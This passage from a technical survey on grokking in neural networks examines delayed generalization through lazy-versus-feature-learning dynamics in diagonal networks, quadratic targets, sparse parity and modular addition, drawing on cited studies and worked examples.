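*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) analyzes the same trade-off for many variables at once. The loss first stays flat, and then the network learns the relevant variables one by one. A smaller initialization also slows the final approach to the solution, long after the network has left the saddle. Training loss stays high along with test loss during the flat period, so this is not grokking.

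### Both solutions in one run

A diagonal network can grok if it starts with large weights and is trained with weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Each weight then also shrinks at the relative rate λ, so the product uᵢvᵢ is no longer constant and equals (s·e^(−λt))² at time t. Once the network has fitted the data, its coefficients are therefore nearly the ones that training without weight decay would have reached from initial weights of size s·e^(−λt).

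A single training run therefore passes through the solutions in the table over time. With s = 10 and λ = 0.001, the network fits the example within about 0.001 units of time, with coefficients (0.4, 0.8). The effective starting size then falls to 1 at time 2,300, to 0.1 at 4,600 and to 0.01 at 6,900, when the coefficients are (0.010, 0.995). The training loss stays close to zero while the coefficients change.

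Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that many other models make the same switch. Their theorem for regression makes these assumptions:

- The output is a smooth function of the weights, and multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.
- The output starts at zero, and the initial gradients at the training examples are linearly independent.
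- The starting size s goes to infinity, while λ shrinks like some negative power of s.

For any small δ > 0, the model at time (1 − δ)·log(s)/λ makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the initial NTK. At some time between log(s)/λ and (1 + δ)·log(s)/λ, its weights come close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weight norm among all weights that fit the data. In a diagonal network, u² + v² can't be smaller than |u² − v²|, so the smallest weight norm corresponds to the smallest ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. The first-order conditions don't guarantee the smallest norm, and Lyu and colleagues leave open whether the diagonal network reaches it.

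The early phase is lazy in a slightly broader sense than usual. The weights shrink a great deal but keep nearly the same direction, so the kernel shrinks without changing which examples count as similar.

The predicted delay grows with the logarithm of the starting size and is inversely proportional to the weight decay. Kumar and colleagues likewise saw the delay vanish in one of their networks when they raised the weight decay fivefold, which they attributed to the kernel starting to change immediately. The switch is sharp only when the delay is much longer than the switch itself. In the diagonal network with λ = 0.001, the effective size takes 2,300 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.1, whatever the value of s. This is as long as the delay when s = 10, and a sixth of the delay when s = 1,000,000.

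Lyu and colleagues tested a classification version of the theorem on 256 examples with 100,000 variables, three of which determined the label. The network soon fitted the training set but failed on new data, and much later its test accuracy jumped to 100%. Each weight started at only about 0.3, which was large enough for lazy training because the early solution spreads over 100,000 tiny coefficients.

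They also built a task where the late solution generalizes worse than the early one. The label depended on a direction that involved all the variables, and a wide gap separated the two classes. With 32 examples, the network reached 100% test accuracy early and then dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance, a failure they call "misgrokking". Leaving the lazy regime helps only if the target is simple in the way that the late phase favors.

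The paper's most algorithm-like example is a multiplication table with 97 rows and columns, where the model was trained on 5% of the entries. The model represents the table as a difference of two matrix products, UUᵀ − VVᵀ, which is the matrix version of u² − v². The theory predicts that the lazy solution reproduces the training entries and fills in zero everywhere else. A small weight norm favors matrices of low rank, and a multiplication table has rank one because each entry is the row's number times the column's number. The training loss fell within about ten steps and the test loss after about a million. The theory's predicted time, log(s)/λ, is roughly 230,000 steps with the settings used, which is about the right order of magnitude.

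### Slow norm reduction without large weights

A delay does not require very large starting weights. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, kept the starting weights fixed at any size and let only the weight decay λ go to zero. They assumed that the loss is smooth, that training without weight decay stays bounded, and that the minima it reaches form a smooth surface with the loss curving upward in every direction off it. Under these conditions, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay and fits the data. From about time 1/λ onward, it drifts along the surface of minima in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, independently reached a very similar result.

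Boursier and colleagues trained the diagonal network on 12 points from a curve made of a constant and two waves, using 61 such components as inputs. With λ = 0.0001, the network fitted the points by time 100 and reached the sparse solution around time 100,000. Their proof does not cover the last part of the path to the sparse solution, because the surface of minima has a singular point where a coefficient and both its weights are zero, as is the case for most coefficients in a sparse solution.

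The drift theorem is about optimization and doesn't guarantee a lower test loss. It also doesn't require the features to change, as an example from Musat shows. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2, starting from the weights (−1, 1). It fits the example within about ten steps, at weights of roughly (0, 2), which give wrong sums for most other pairs. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line of solutions to about (1, 1), which is addition. The features are x₁ and x₂ throughout and the kernel never changes, yet the test loss falls long after the training loss. A delayed drop in test loss alone therefore doesn't show that a network has left the lazy regime.

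A network that learns a hidden quadratic function can show grokking without weight decay, although Boursier and colleagues believed that regression tasks show it only with weight decay. Their view is right for a diagonal network under gradient flow, because the weights stop moving once the training error is zero.

### Large steps, and what sparsity leaves out

The results so far assume very small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended the sparse limit to ordinary gradient descent, with conditions on the step size. At large learning rates, the starting size alone no longer determines the solution. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, point out that each finite step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − (ηg)², where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the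 coefficient. This shrinks the effective starting size most for the variables with the largest gradients, and a smaller effective size increases the coefficient's penalty in Q. If those are the relevant variables, the network ends at a solution that uses more variables. Large steps also push the coefficients in a direction that depends on the signs of the early gradients, which can restore sparsity or reduce it further.

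Even when training finds the sparse solution, that solution is a poor proxy for an algorithm. The pair (2, 0) also solves β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 with one variable, and training from small weights leads to (0, 1) instead only because (0, 1) has a smaller absolute norm. If we measure the first variable in units a tenth the size, the equation becomes 10β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, and (0.2, 0) has the smallest absolute norm. The network would then use the first variable instead of the second, although the data are the same.

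Sparse regression also does not require a network whose features change. Nishiyama and Imaizumi show that a diagonal network trained with weight decay reaches the same solution as linear regression with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A linear model with fixed features can use that penalty directly. The failure on this task therefore comes from combining a badly aligned kernel with a preference for small L2 norms.

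The useful features also exist from the start, one per variable, and training only has to select them. In modular addition, a single variable such as "the first number is 3" gives no information about the sum when the other number is random, so there is no small set of variables to select.

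## Learning a hidden quadratic function: delayed feature learning produces grokking

In sparse regression training only selects among existing features, but a network that must learn the square of an unknown combination of its inputs has to construct the useful one. Kumar and colleagues chose this task as the simplest one in which they could watch a network leave the lazy regime and grok. The input x has D independent, normally distributed components with variance 1/D, and the target is

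y(x) = ½(β·x)²,

where β is a fixed vector that the network has to find. The rule is compact, because D numbers describe β and the rest is one squaring.

### The network and its kernel

The network has N hidden units and computes

f(x) = (α/N)·[φ(w₁·x) + … + φ(w_N·x)], with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The output weights stay fixed at 1, so training changes only the weight vectors wᵢ. The constant ε sets how strongly the activation function curves, and α is the output scale. Since φ has only a linear and a quadratic term, the output depends on the weight vectors through just two averages, their mean w̄ and their second moment M, which is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ:

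f(x) = α·w̄·x + (αε/2)·xᵀMx.

The output gradient for unit i is (α/N)·(1 + ε·wᵢ·x)·x. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs and adding over the units gives the NTK, apart from a constant factor α²/N that the learning rate can absorb:

K(x, x′) = (x·x′)·[1 + ε·w̄·(x + x′) + ε²·xᵀMx′].

In a wide network with random initial weights of variance 1, w̄ is nearly zero and M is nearly the identity matrix. The initial kernel is then x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)², which treats all directions alike and so carries no information about β.

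The network computes the target exactly when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε). All the weight vectors then lie along the line through β, pointing in both directions so that their linear terms cancel. For large α, Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's initial output, so the changes in w̄ and M must take these values instead. As α grows, the required change in M shrinks, and so does the change in the kernel.

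### How many examples fixed features need

The eigenfunctions of the initial kernel fall into three groups. The numbers in the table use D = 100 and ε = 0.25, as in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with 500 hidden units and 450 training examples.

| Eigenfunctions | Number | Eigenvalue | Value | Share of the target |
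|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single input variables | D = 100 | 1/D | 0.01 | none |
| Squared length of x | 1 | ε²(D + 2)/D² | 0.00064 | about a third |
| Other quadratic functions | D(D + 1)/2 − 1 = 5,049 | 2ε²/D² | 0.0000125 | about two thirds |

The main text of Kumar and colleagues' paper prints the last eigenvalue as 2ε/D². This is a slip, since the kernel contains ε² and the derivation in their appendix arrives at 2ε²/D². At ε = 0.25 the printed formula is four times too large. (The appendix in turn omits ε² from the eigenvalue of the squared length.)

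In high dimensions the squared length of x is always close to 1, so learning it amounts to learning the average answer. Everything that depends on the direction of β lies in the 5,049 functions in the last row. Lazy training learns these 800 times more slowly than the linear functions, which are useless for this target.

Kumar and colleagues estimate the number of examples that the initial kernel needs as the inverse of the eigenvalue. With the corrected eigenvalue this is D²/(2ε²), or 80,000 examples, which scales correctly with D but not with ε. The kernel can express only combinations of 100 linear and 5,050 quadratic functions, so without noise 5,150 examples determine the target for any ε. A theorem in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) shows that far fewer are not enough. They define the learnability of a function as the fraction of it that kernel regression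 recovers on average, and prove that the learnabilities of a complete set of orthogonal functions add up to at most the number of examples. The 5,049 functions have equal eigenvalues, so they are equally learnable, and from 450 examples the kernel recovers at most 450/5,049, or 9%, of each. A smaller ε mainly makes them slower to learn.

Now suppose that the weight vectors have turned so that w̄ = 0 and M lies entirely along β, with the same total size as before. The kernel then contains only 100 quadratic functions, the products of β·x with each input variable, instead of 5,050. This makes 200 examples enough, and the eigenvalue of (β·x)² is 150 times larger than the initial kernel's eigenvalue for such functions. The network has to find β from the same data, but β has only 100 unknown components. Earlier theory cited by Kumar and colleagues shows that two-layer networks training on fresh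 data can learn such targets from a number of examples proportional to D. Feature learning can therefore succeed with between roughly D and D² examples, where the initial kernel fails.

More data would close this gap, because the linearized network can represent the target. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied quadratic targets with unlimited data and a purely quadratic activation. Once the network had at least as many units as input dimensions, its linearized version reached zero error. At half that width, their formula leaves the linearized network with about a quarter of the error on a target with one hidden direction, while full training can remove all of it. When the hidden units were random and only the output weights were trained, the network did hardly better than a constant prediction on such a target in high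 dimensions, even with many more units than dimensions.

### Why the test loss rises before it falls

Because the output depends only on w̄ and M, Kumar and colleagues could split the test loss into three parts:

test loss = ¼·(|β|²/D − αε·Tr(M)/D)² + |αεM − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D.

Here Tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and the squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The first part is the squared difference between the average answer and the average output. The middle part measures how far M is from pointing along β. The last part is the error from linear functions, which the target does not contain.

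Training fits the linear functions first because their eigenvalues are largest. In any finite sample they correlate with the target by chance, so using them lowers the training loss and raises the test loss. Simon and colleagues' formulas estimate the size of this effect. If β has squared length D, always predicting zero gives a test loss of 0.75, and the best constant prediction gives 0.50. Kernel regression trained on 450 examples gives about 0.60, of which 0.13 comes from spurious linear functions. Trained on 50 examples, it gives about 1.2, which is worse than always predicting zero.

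In the runs of Kumar and colleagues, the linear part grew first and caused a peak in the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights began to align with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell.

Alignment starts slowly because its growth depends on the overlap β·w between a weight vector w and β, which is small and random at initialization. When the error equals the target, the gradient step averaged over all inputs moves w along β in proportion to ε(β·w). Each vector therefore turns further towards or away from β, depending on which way it already leans, and alignment grows exponentially.

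It also needs some remaining training error, because there is no weight decay to keep the weights changing. The 100 linear functions can't fit all 450 examples, and the remaining error disappears slowly because the quadratic eigenvalues are so small. The training loss is therefore low but not zero during the delay. This lets the network grok without weight decay, although Boursier and colleagues note that the transition then tends to come later and be less sharp.

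### Varying the output scale and the alignment

Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² so that the network's output would change at the same initial speed for every α. The weights then move at a speed proportional to 1/α, so they take longer to change direction when α is large.

The delay accordingly lengthened as α increased. At small α, the features changed from the beginning, so there was no delay, and the final test loss was also lower. Networks with very large α ended near the poor solution found by kernel regression with the initial NTK. Changing the size σ of the initial weights instead gave the same pattern, and for a standard two-layer network the final test loss depended on σ and α almost only through the product σ²α.

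Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, which was longest in networks with large α and small ε. Yet networks with a small ε finished with a lower test loss than those with a larger one. Kumar and colleagues conclude that bad initial features can be an advantage because they make the network learn good ones. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance the weights must travel to fit labels y is roughly yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix on the training inputs. When the labels lie along eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues, this distance is large and the linear approximation is more likely to break down.

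However, the ε experiment changes more than alignment. The quadratic part of the output is (αε/2)·xᵀMx, and only this part can represent the target. Halving ε also halves its scale, so M must change twice as much, which would encourage feature learning even if alignment played no role.

A cleaner test left α and ε unchanged and added a component of the solution to the initial weights. Even a small component removed the rise in test loss.

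Jiang and colleagues instead changed the optimizer. With their optimizer, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks at a rate of λ/(μ + λ) rather than λ, where μ is a small constant, so error in the slow directions shrinks nearly as fast as in the fast ones. The delay on the quadratic task became much shorter and no longer depended on α. They take this as evidence that grokking networks are moving slowly through the lazy regime during the delay. But this optimizer also changes how quickly the weight vectors turn, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the lazy phase.

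### Dataset size and labels made from the kernel

Grokking on this account needs a training set of intermediate size, as well as a lazy start and a misaligned kernel. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the quadratic task with 50, 120 and 500 examples. With 50, the network fitted the training set using linear functions and never generalized. With 120, it grokked, and with 500, the training and test losses fell together.

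The network probably succeeded smoothly with 500 examples because it learned its features while it was still fitting the training data. The initial features may still not have been good enough. If those runs also used 100 dimensions and ε = 0.25, kernel regression would have a test loss of about 0.58, worse than a constant prediction.

To vary the alignment on its own, they kept the Gaussian inputs and used an eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix as the labels:

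- With the 1st eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue, the network generalized immediately.
- With the 70th, it fitted the training data first and generalized later.
- With the 100th, it did not generalize from the data available.

For a given eigenvector, adding examples eventually eliminated the delay. This is good evidence that alignment controls the delay, and the method works for any set of inputs. It also shows that grokking can occur without a rule to discover, because nobody designed the 70th eigenvector to follow one. For tasks without a known formula, Kumar and colleagues measure alignment as yᵀKy/(|K|·|y|²), where K is the initial kernel matrix and y contains the test labels.

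### Weight norm or laziness

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed a competing explanation in *Omnigrok*. They found that networks could fit the training data at any weight norm above a certain value but generalized well only near that value. A network that starts with large weights therefore overfits quickly and generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk them.

In their simplest example, a student network learns to imitate a randomly initialized teacher. Both networks have five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. The student saw 100 training examples. When its initial weights were twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized sooner with more. The time to generalization was inversely proportional to the weight decay. When its initial weights were half the usual size, it always generalized quickly.

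Kumar and colleagues kept the doubled weights and varied only α. A smaller α removed the delay and a larger one extended it, which suggests that large weights matter because they make training lazy. Their quadratic task is a more direct counterexample to the weight-norm account, because the network groks under plain gradient descent without weight decay, even though its weight norm rises during training. The norm also rises in a modular-addition network they trained.

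The student-teacher experiment is weak evidence for either side, as Kumar and colleagues show in their appendix. Because this is a regression task, "accuracy" means the share of outputs within a chosen distance of the right answer. Changing that distance made grokking appear or disappear in the same run, and the training and test losses fell together throughout.

For handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, Liu and colleagues produced delayed generalization by training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by reducing α to 0.0001 without changing the initial weights. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by eight and saw delays with three optimizers, though the weight norm rose, fell or stayed level depending on the optimizer. Shrinking weights can still cause the late improvement in some cases. When Jiang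 and colleagues trained on 200 images with a different loss function, the training loss reached zero, and weight decay alone then raised test accuracy from about 55% to 75%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

A further problem with the digit experiment is that it doesn't show nearly frozen features giving way to better ones. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how useful the features were by repeatedly fitting a new linear classifier to the last hidden layer during training. This classifier's accuracy fell before the delayed improvement, so the features were changing and getting worse. Both the decline and the delay disappeared with ordinary initial weights and the full dataset. Even so, the output scale may well control the delay on MNIST.

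Chou and colleagues also examined three algorithmic tasks, where the features did improve. They tracked the smallest number of random dimensions that kept the classes separable. Between 5% and 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. This rules out the strict version of the hypothesis, in which features stay fixed until grokking starts. The result fits the quadratic model better, because alignment in that model grows from the first step but is at first too small to lower the test loss.

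### What the theory leaves open

Kumar and colleagues do not predict how many examples a network needs to grok or when the transition will happen. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives a calibrated law for the delay under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It linearizes the network around the weights at the end of memorization and assumes the useful features exist by then. The paper calls its explanation compatible with the lazy-to-rich account. In the quadratic task, however, the decisive change in the features comes after the training loss is low, so the two explanations attribute the delay to different events.

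The effect of adaptive optimizers is also poorly understood, even though most earlier grokking experiments used them. One transformer trained with AdamW departed from its linear approximation early and still grokked. Kumar and colleagues describe delayed feature learning as sufficient but not necessary for grokking. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) confirms that other mechanisms exist by proving lower bounds on the delay in ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients and has fixed features.

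Networks can also lose good features later in training. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analyzed wide networks learning a function of one hidden direction from noisy data. Starting from small output weights, the networks learned the direction early, while training and test error fell together. They began to overfit only after a time proportional to their width. As they fit the noise, they lost the hidden direction, and their test error rose to that of a kernel method with fixed features.

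Kumar and colleagues also saw grokking when the target depended on two or three hidden directions, when they trained the output weights too, and when they used polynomials of degree three and four with a matching activation function and more data. The initial kernel, whose features are fixed, needs on the order of Dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k. The same scaling applies to a parity, which is the product of k input bits that are each +1 or −1.

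## Sparse parity: finding a few relevant bits among many

In the sparse parity task, the input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The learner doesn't know which k bits matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb with n switches, of which only k work. Flipping a working switch changes the light, whatever the positions of the others.

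The rule is short, because a list of k positions describes it completely. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible lists. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong lists, so checking every list against about 20 examples is usually enough to find the right one.

Sparse parity is hard because a partly correct list of relevant bits predicts y no better than chance. Suppose the answer is y = x₁x₂. When x₁ is +1, y equals x₂, which is +1 half the time. When x₁ is −1, y equals −x₂, which is also +1 half the time. So x₁ alone gives no information about y, and neither does x₂. The guess x₁x₃ is right only when x₂ = x₃, which happens half the time, so a list with one correct bit scores the same as a list with none. The same is true for any k, since two different parities always agree on exactly half of all inputs.

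The task is easy with the right features. The product x₁x₂ equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1 for all four combinations of the two bits, and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. One unit needs input weights of +1 on the two relevant bits, the other needs weights of −1 on them, and both need weights of 0 on the remaining bits.

### How many fixed features the task needs

Suppose we choose D features before seeing any labels, and training only decides how to combine them linearly. We can treat functions of the n bits as vectors, where the dot product of two functions is the average of their product. Each parity then has length 1, and different parities are perpendicular. The combinations of the D features form a D-dimensional space, and the best approximation to a parity is its projection onto that space. By Bessel's inequality, the squared lengths of these projections sum to at most D over all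 parities. Averaged over the 19,600 possible targets, the features therefore capture at most a fraction D/19,600 of the target's squared length. With 1,000 features, this is at most about 5%, however much training data there is.

The same count limits what a kernel can learn from few examples, because a kernel machine trained on m examples combines only m functions, one per example. So m takes the place of D, and 1,000 examples also capture at most about 5% on average, even if the network is infinitely wide. For a low squared error, both the number of fixed features and the number of examples have to be on the order of nᵏ. (A different argument, based on symmetry, limits kernels on modular addition.)

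The published versions of this bound differ in what they cover:

- Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, bound the squared error for any kernel with a given number of features. This includes the initial NTK of a finite network, which has one feature per weight. For kernels with infinitely many features, they give a bound that depends on the size of the coefficients instead.
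- Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, also allow the features to be random, as they are in the NTK of a randomly initialized network.
- Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use the hinge loss, which is 1 for a predictor that always outputs zero. They show that with too few features and coefficients of limited size, the loss on some parity stays close to 1. They state the same bound for the error rate, but this can't be right as written, because a constant guess is wrong only half the time.

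The squared-error bounds don't guarantee that a kernel misclassifies many inputs. A predictor can have a large squared error on a parity and still get most of the signs right if its outputs vary enormously in size. Kamath and colleagues point out that proving a strong bound on the misclassification rate with the same technique would resolve a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

The contrast with feature learning is sharpest for narrow networks. A network with 30 inputs and ten hidden units has 320 weights, counting an additive constant for each unit. There are 27,405 possible parities of four input bits, so with 320 weights the linearized network captures about 1% of a parity on average. Barak and colleagues trained networks of this size to 100% accuracy on the same task.

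### A small signal in the gradient

Since knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the label, it is not obvious how gradient descent can make progress. Barak and colleagues explain how it can with a single ReLU unit whose input weights all start at 1, so that the unit is active when most of the bits are +1. For a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the gradient for weight i has the same magnitude as the average of y·xᵢ over all inputs, where inputs that leave the unit inactive count as zero.

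With n = 51 and k = 2, y·x₁ equals x₂ for the relevant bit x₁. When most bits are +1, x₂ is slightly more likely to be +1, and the average is 0.056. For an irrelevant bit x₃, y·x₃ is the product x₁x₂x₃, which depends much less on the majority, and the average is only −0.0011. The weights on the two relevant bits therefore change 49 times faster than the others. The unit's gradient can be used to identify the relevant bits even though its output predicts y no better than chance.

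The signal is weaker for larger k. With k = 4, the gradient is about 0.0011 for relevant weights and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones. Averaging over m examples leaves a random error of about 0.7/√m, so it takes roughly 380,000 examples to reduce the error to the size of the relevant weights' gradient, compared with 160 for k = 2. The number of examples needed to identify the bits from this gradient grows like n^(k − 1).

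The loss can stay flat while the relevant weights grow, because the unit's sum still contains many irrelevant bits. Barak and colleagues solved a simplified model that shows this. The model divides the bits into k groups with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², so it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t and becomes arbitrarily large as t approaches 1. If each group has 100 bits, the irrelevant ones add a random number of typical size 10 to the group's sum, and the error stays above 49% for about two thirds of the run. With 10,000 bits per group, the error stays above 49% for about 97% of the run.

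Very small initial weights, which encouraged feature learning in the earlier tasks, can make parity harder to learn. If the activation function is smooth, the leading part of the gradient for a relevant weight contains the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. For k = 4, making the input weights ten times smaller makes this product a thousand times smaller. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth two-layer network with weights near zero is, to leading order, a linear function of its input. Its theory explains plateaus that lengthen as the initial weights shrink. But a linear function has zero correlation with a parity of two or more bits, so learning parity has to start from the terms that the theory leaves out. ReLU units are less sensitive to the size of the initial weights, because shrinking a unit's input weights and additive constant together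 doesn't change which inputs activate it.

Malach and colleagues proved that if a network starts with zero output and gradient descent succeeds despite small errors in the gradient, then the initial NTK can do at least slightly better than always predicting zero. Otherwise the initial gradient would be so small that the errors could cancel it, and the weights would never move. The kernel's advantage can be tiny, however. The same researchers constructed a network that learns a parity exactly in one gradient step, on data that include a small share of inputs with biased bits. On the same data, kernels of moderate size barely improve on predicting zero.

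### Experiments and limits

Barak and colleagues tested 15 configurations, including ordinary ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 units and networks with a single specially designed unit. They used 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, and drew fresh examples at every step. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 and tried three loss functions and three types of random initialization. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also learned the task, but less reliably.

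Most runs had a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the error, but the network does not seem to find the solution by chance. A random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples the network saw. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since initialization grew steadily, and it grew in a clearly different way when the labels were pure noise.

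A plateau followed by a sudden drop does not by itself show that a network is constructing features. In *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, Nam (2024) studied a network learning many parities that occurred with different frequencies. A simpler model with all these parities built in as features predicted when the network would suddenly learn each one. The simpler model learns abruptly because it multiplies weights in successive layers.

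Feature learning doesn't remove the difficulty of the search. Edelman and colleagues consider a network with r weights that takes T gradient steps, where each gradient may contain errors of size up to τ. Estimating gradients to this precision takes about 1/τ² examples. They show that if

r·T/(τ²·δ) ≤ ½ · (number of possible parities),

then for some parity there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the weights remain independent of which bits matter. With 100 bits, 20 of them relevant, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ parities. A network with a million weights, a million steps and about a million examples then has less than a 1% chance of learning anything about the worst-case parity, although the rule is just a list of 20 positions.

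This limit assumes worst-case errors in the gradients and doesn't apply to all algorithms. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can find a parity from about n examples if the labels are free of noise. The networks evidently use a different method, because they still learned a parity of three bits out of 50 when Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random.

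### Width as a supply of well-placed units

The proofs for narrow networks show an advantage over kernels in the number of features but not in the number of examples. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) obtains the same kind of result as Barak and colleagues, with a required width that doesn't depend on n but a number of examples still on the order of nᵏ. Edelman and colleagues showed that a wider network can learn from fewer examples, because having more units makes it more likely that some start in a favorable position.

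Suppose each unit starts with nonzero weights on 10 random bits out of 100, and four bits are relevant. The chance that a given unit includes all four is about 1 in 19,000, so a network with a few tens of thousands of units probably contains at least one such unit. Its relevant bits have to be distinguished from only six others instead of 96, which takes fewer examples. The number needed is roughly proportional to 10³ for this unit and 100³ for a unit connected to every bit. With even fewer initial connections per unit, units that include all four relevant bits are rarer but need less data.

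Edelman and colleagues tested this with about 200,000 training runs on fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples. The inputs had 50 to 300 bits, three or four of them relevant, and the networks had 10 to 100,000 hidden units. Widening the network never noticeably reduced the success rate, and for some dataset sizes it raised the rate from 0% to 100%. Wide networks reached perfect accuracy with far fewer than nᵏ examples, even with ordinary dense initial weights, although starting each unit with two nonzero weights worked better. Adding data sometimes lowered the success rate, and the researchers could not explain why.

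They also tested whether the successful units had started with favorable weights. After training a network of 100 units on a parity of five bits, they kept only the five units with the largest weights, reset them to their initial weights and trained them again. The five units learned quickly, but usually did not when they started from new random weights instead.

Width was less useful when every training step had fresh data. Barak and colleagues tested networks with up to three million units and found that the time to success stopped falling beyond a certain width. More units mainly made very slow runs rarer. Width probably matters less here because even an ordinary unit eventually accumulates enough signal from unlimited data, whereas with a small fixed dataset the signal may stay below the noise in all but the luckiest units.

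This works only if the lucky units can grow. When the features can change, these units receive a clearer signal and grow until they determine the prediction. In a very wide network with the NTK scaling, they cannot grow, so one lucky unit in 19,000 keeps contributing only about 1/19,000 of the kernel, and the bound of order nᵏ examples applies.

Which effect dominates therefore depends on how the learning rate and output scale change with width. Edelman and colleagues used a library's default dense initialization for many of their networks and kept the learning rate at 0.1 for all widths. In the standard parametrization, a network approaches the lazy limit only if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/width, so their networks were not approaching it. If they had reduced the learning rate this way, extra width should eventually have stopped reducing the number of examples needed. Whether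 the network is lazy matters less with more than about nᵏ examples, because a sufficiently wide lazy network can then learn the parity too.

### The kernel during grokking

Barak and colleagues found that networks trained on small fixed parity datasets can grok, meaning that they generalize long after fitting the training data. Their networks had 100 ReLU units and were trained with weight decay. Stronger weight decay let the network generalize from fewer examples, but too much prevented it from learning at all. *A Tale of Two Circuits* examined individual units during the transition to generalization. The weights of a small group of units grew rapidly, and these units came to dominate the predictions, while the weights of the others slowly decayed.

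Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, measured the empirical NTK at different stages of training. While the network was overfitting, the kernel's top eigenfunctions, which the network learns fastest, were spurious features. Later they lined up with the relevant input bits, and the network began to generalize. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives a similar signature for the kernel of the hidden activations, in which one eigenvalue separates from the rest when units align with the hidden parity.

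These measurements fit Kumar and colleagues' proposal that grokking is a late transition out of the lazy regime, but they don't establish it, because the spurious eigenfunctions could belong either to a kernel that has hardly changed since initialization or to one that training has already reshaped to fit the particular examples. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites another study in which the empirical NTK changed substantially before test performance improved. The paper concludes that such measurements show that features change but not why, and it proposes weight decay as the cause.

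## Modular addition in two-layer networks: what a kernel cannot learn and how the circuit forms

In modular addition, a network must add two numbers a and b on a clock with p hours, like the 97-hour clock described at the start. The experiments below represent each number with p inputs, of which one is on and the rest are zero (one-hot encoding). This encoding doesn't indicate that 4 comes after 3. A network with a single hidden layer can still do the task, and it is simple enough that researchers can write down working weights by hand, prove what its initial kernel cannot learn, and follow how its features form.

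### Addition as rotation

A compact algorithm for the task uses the fact that angles wrap around as hours do. Choose a whole number k as the frequency, let ω = 2πk/p, and represent each number n by the point (cos ωn, sin ωn) on a circle. Two standard formulas then combine the points for a and b into the point for their sum:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb

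Each candidate answer c gets the score

cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) · cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) · sin ωc,

which, for prime p, equals 1 at the right answer and less everywhere else.

For p = 7, the correct answer to 5 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The angle-addition formulas combine them into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The algorithm doesn't need to subtract 7, because nine steps of one-seventh of a circle end at the same point as two.

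| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
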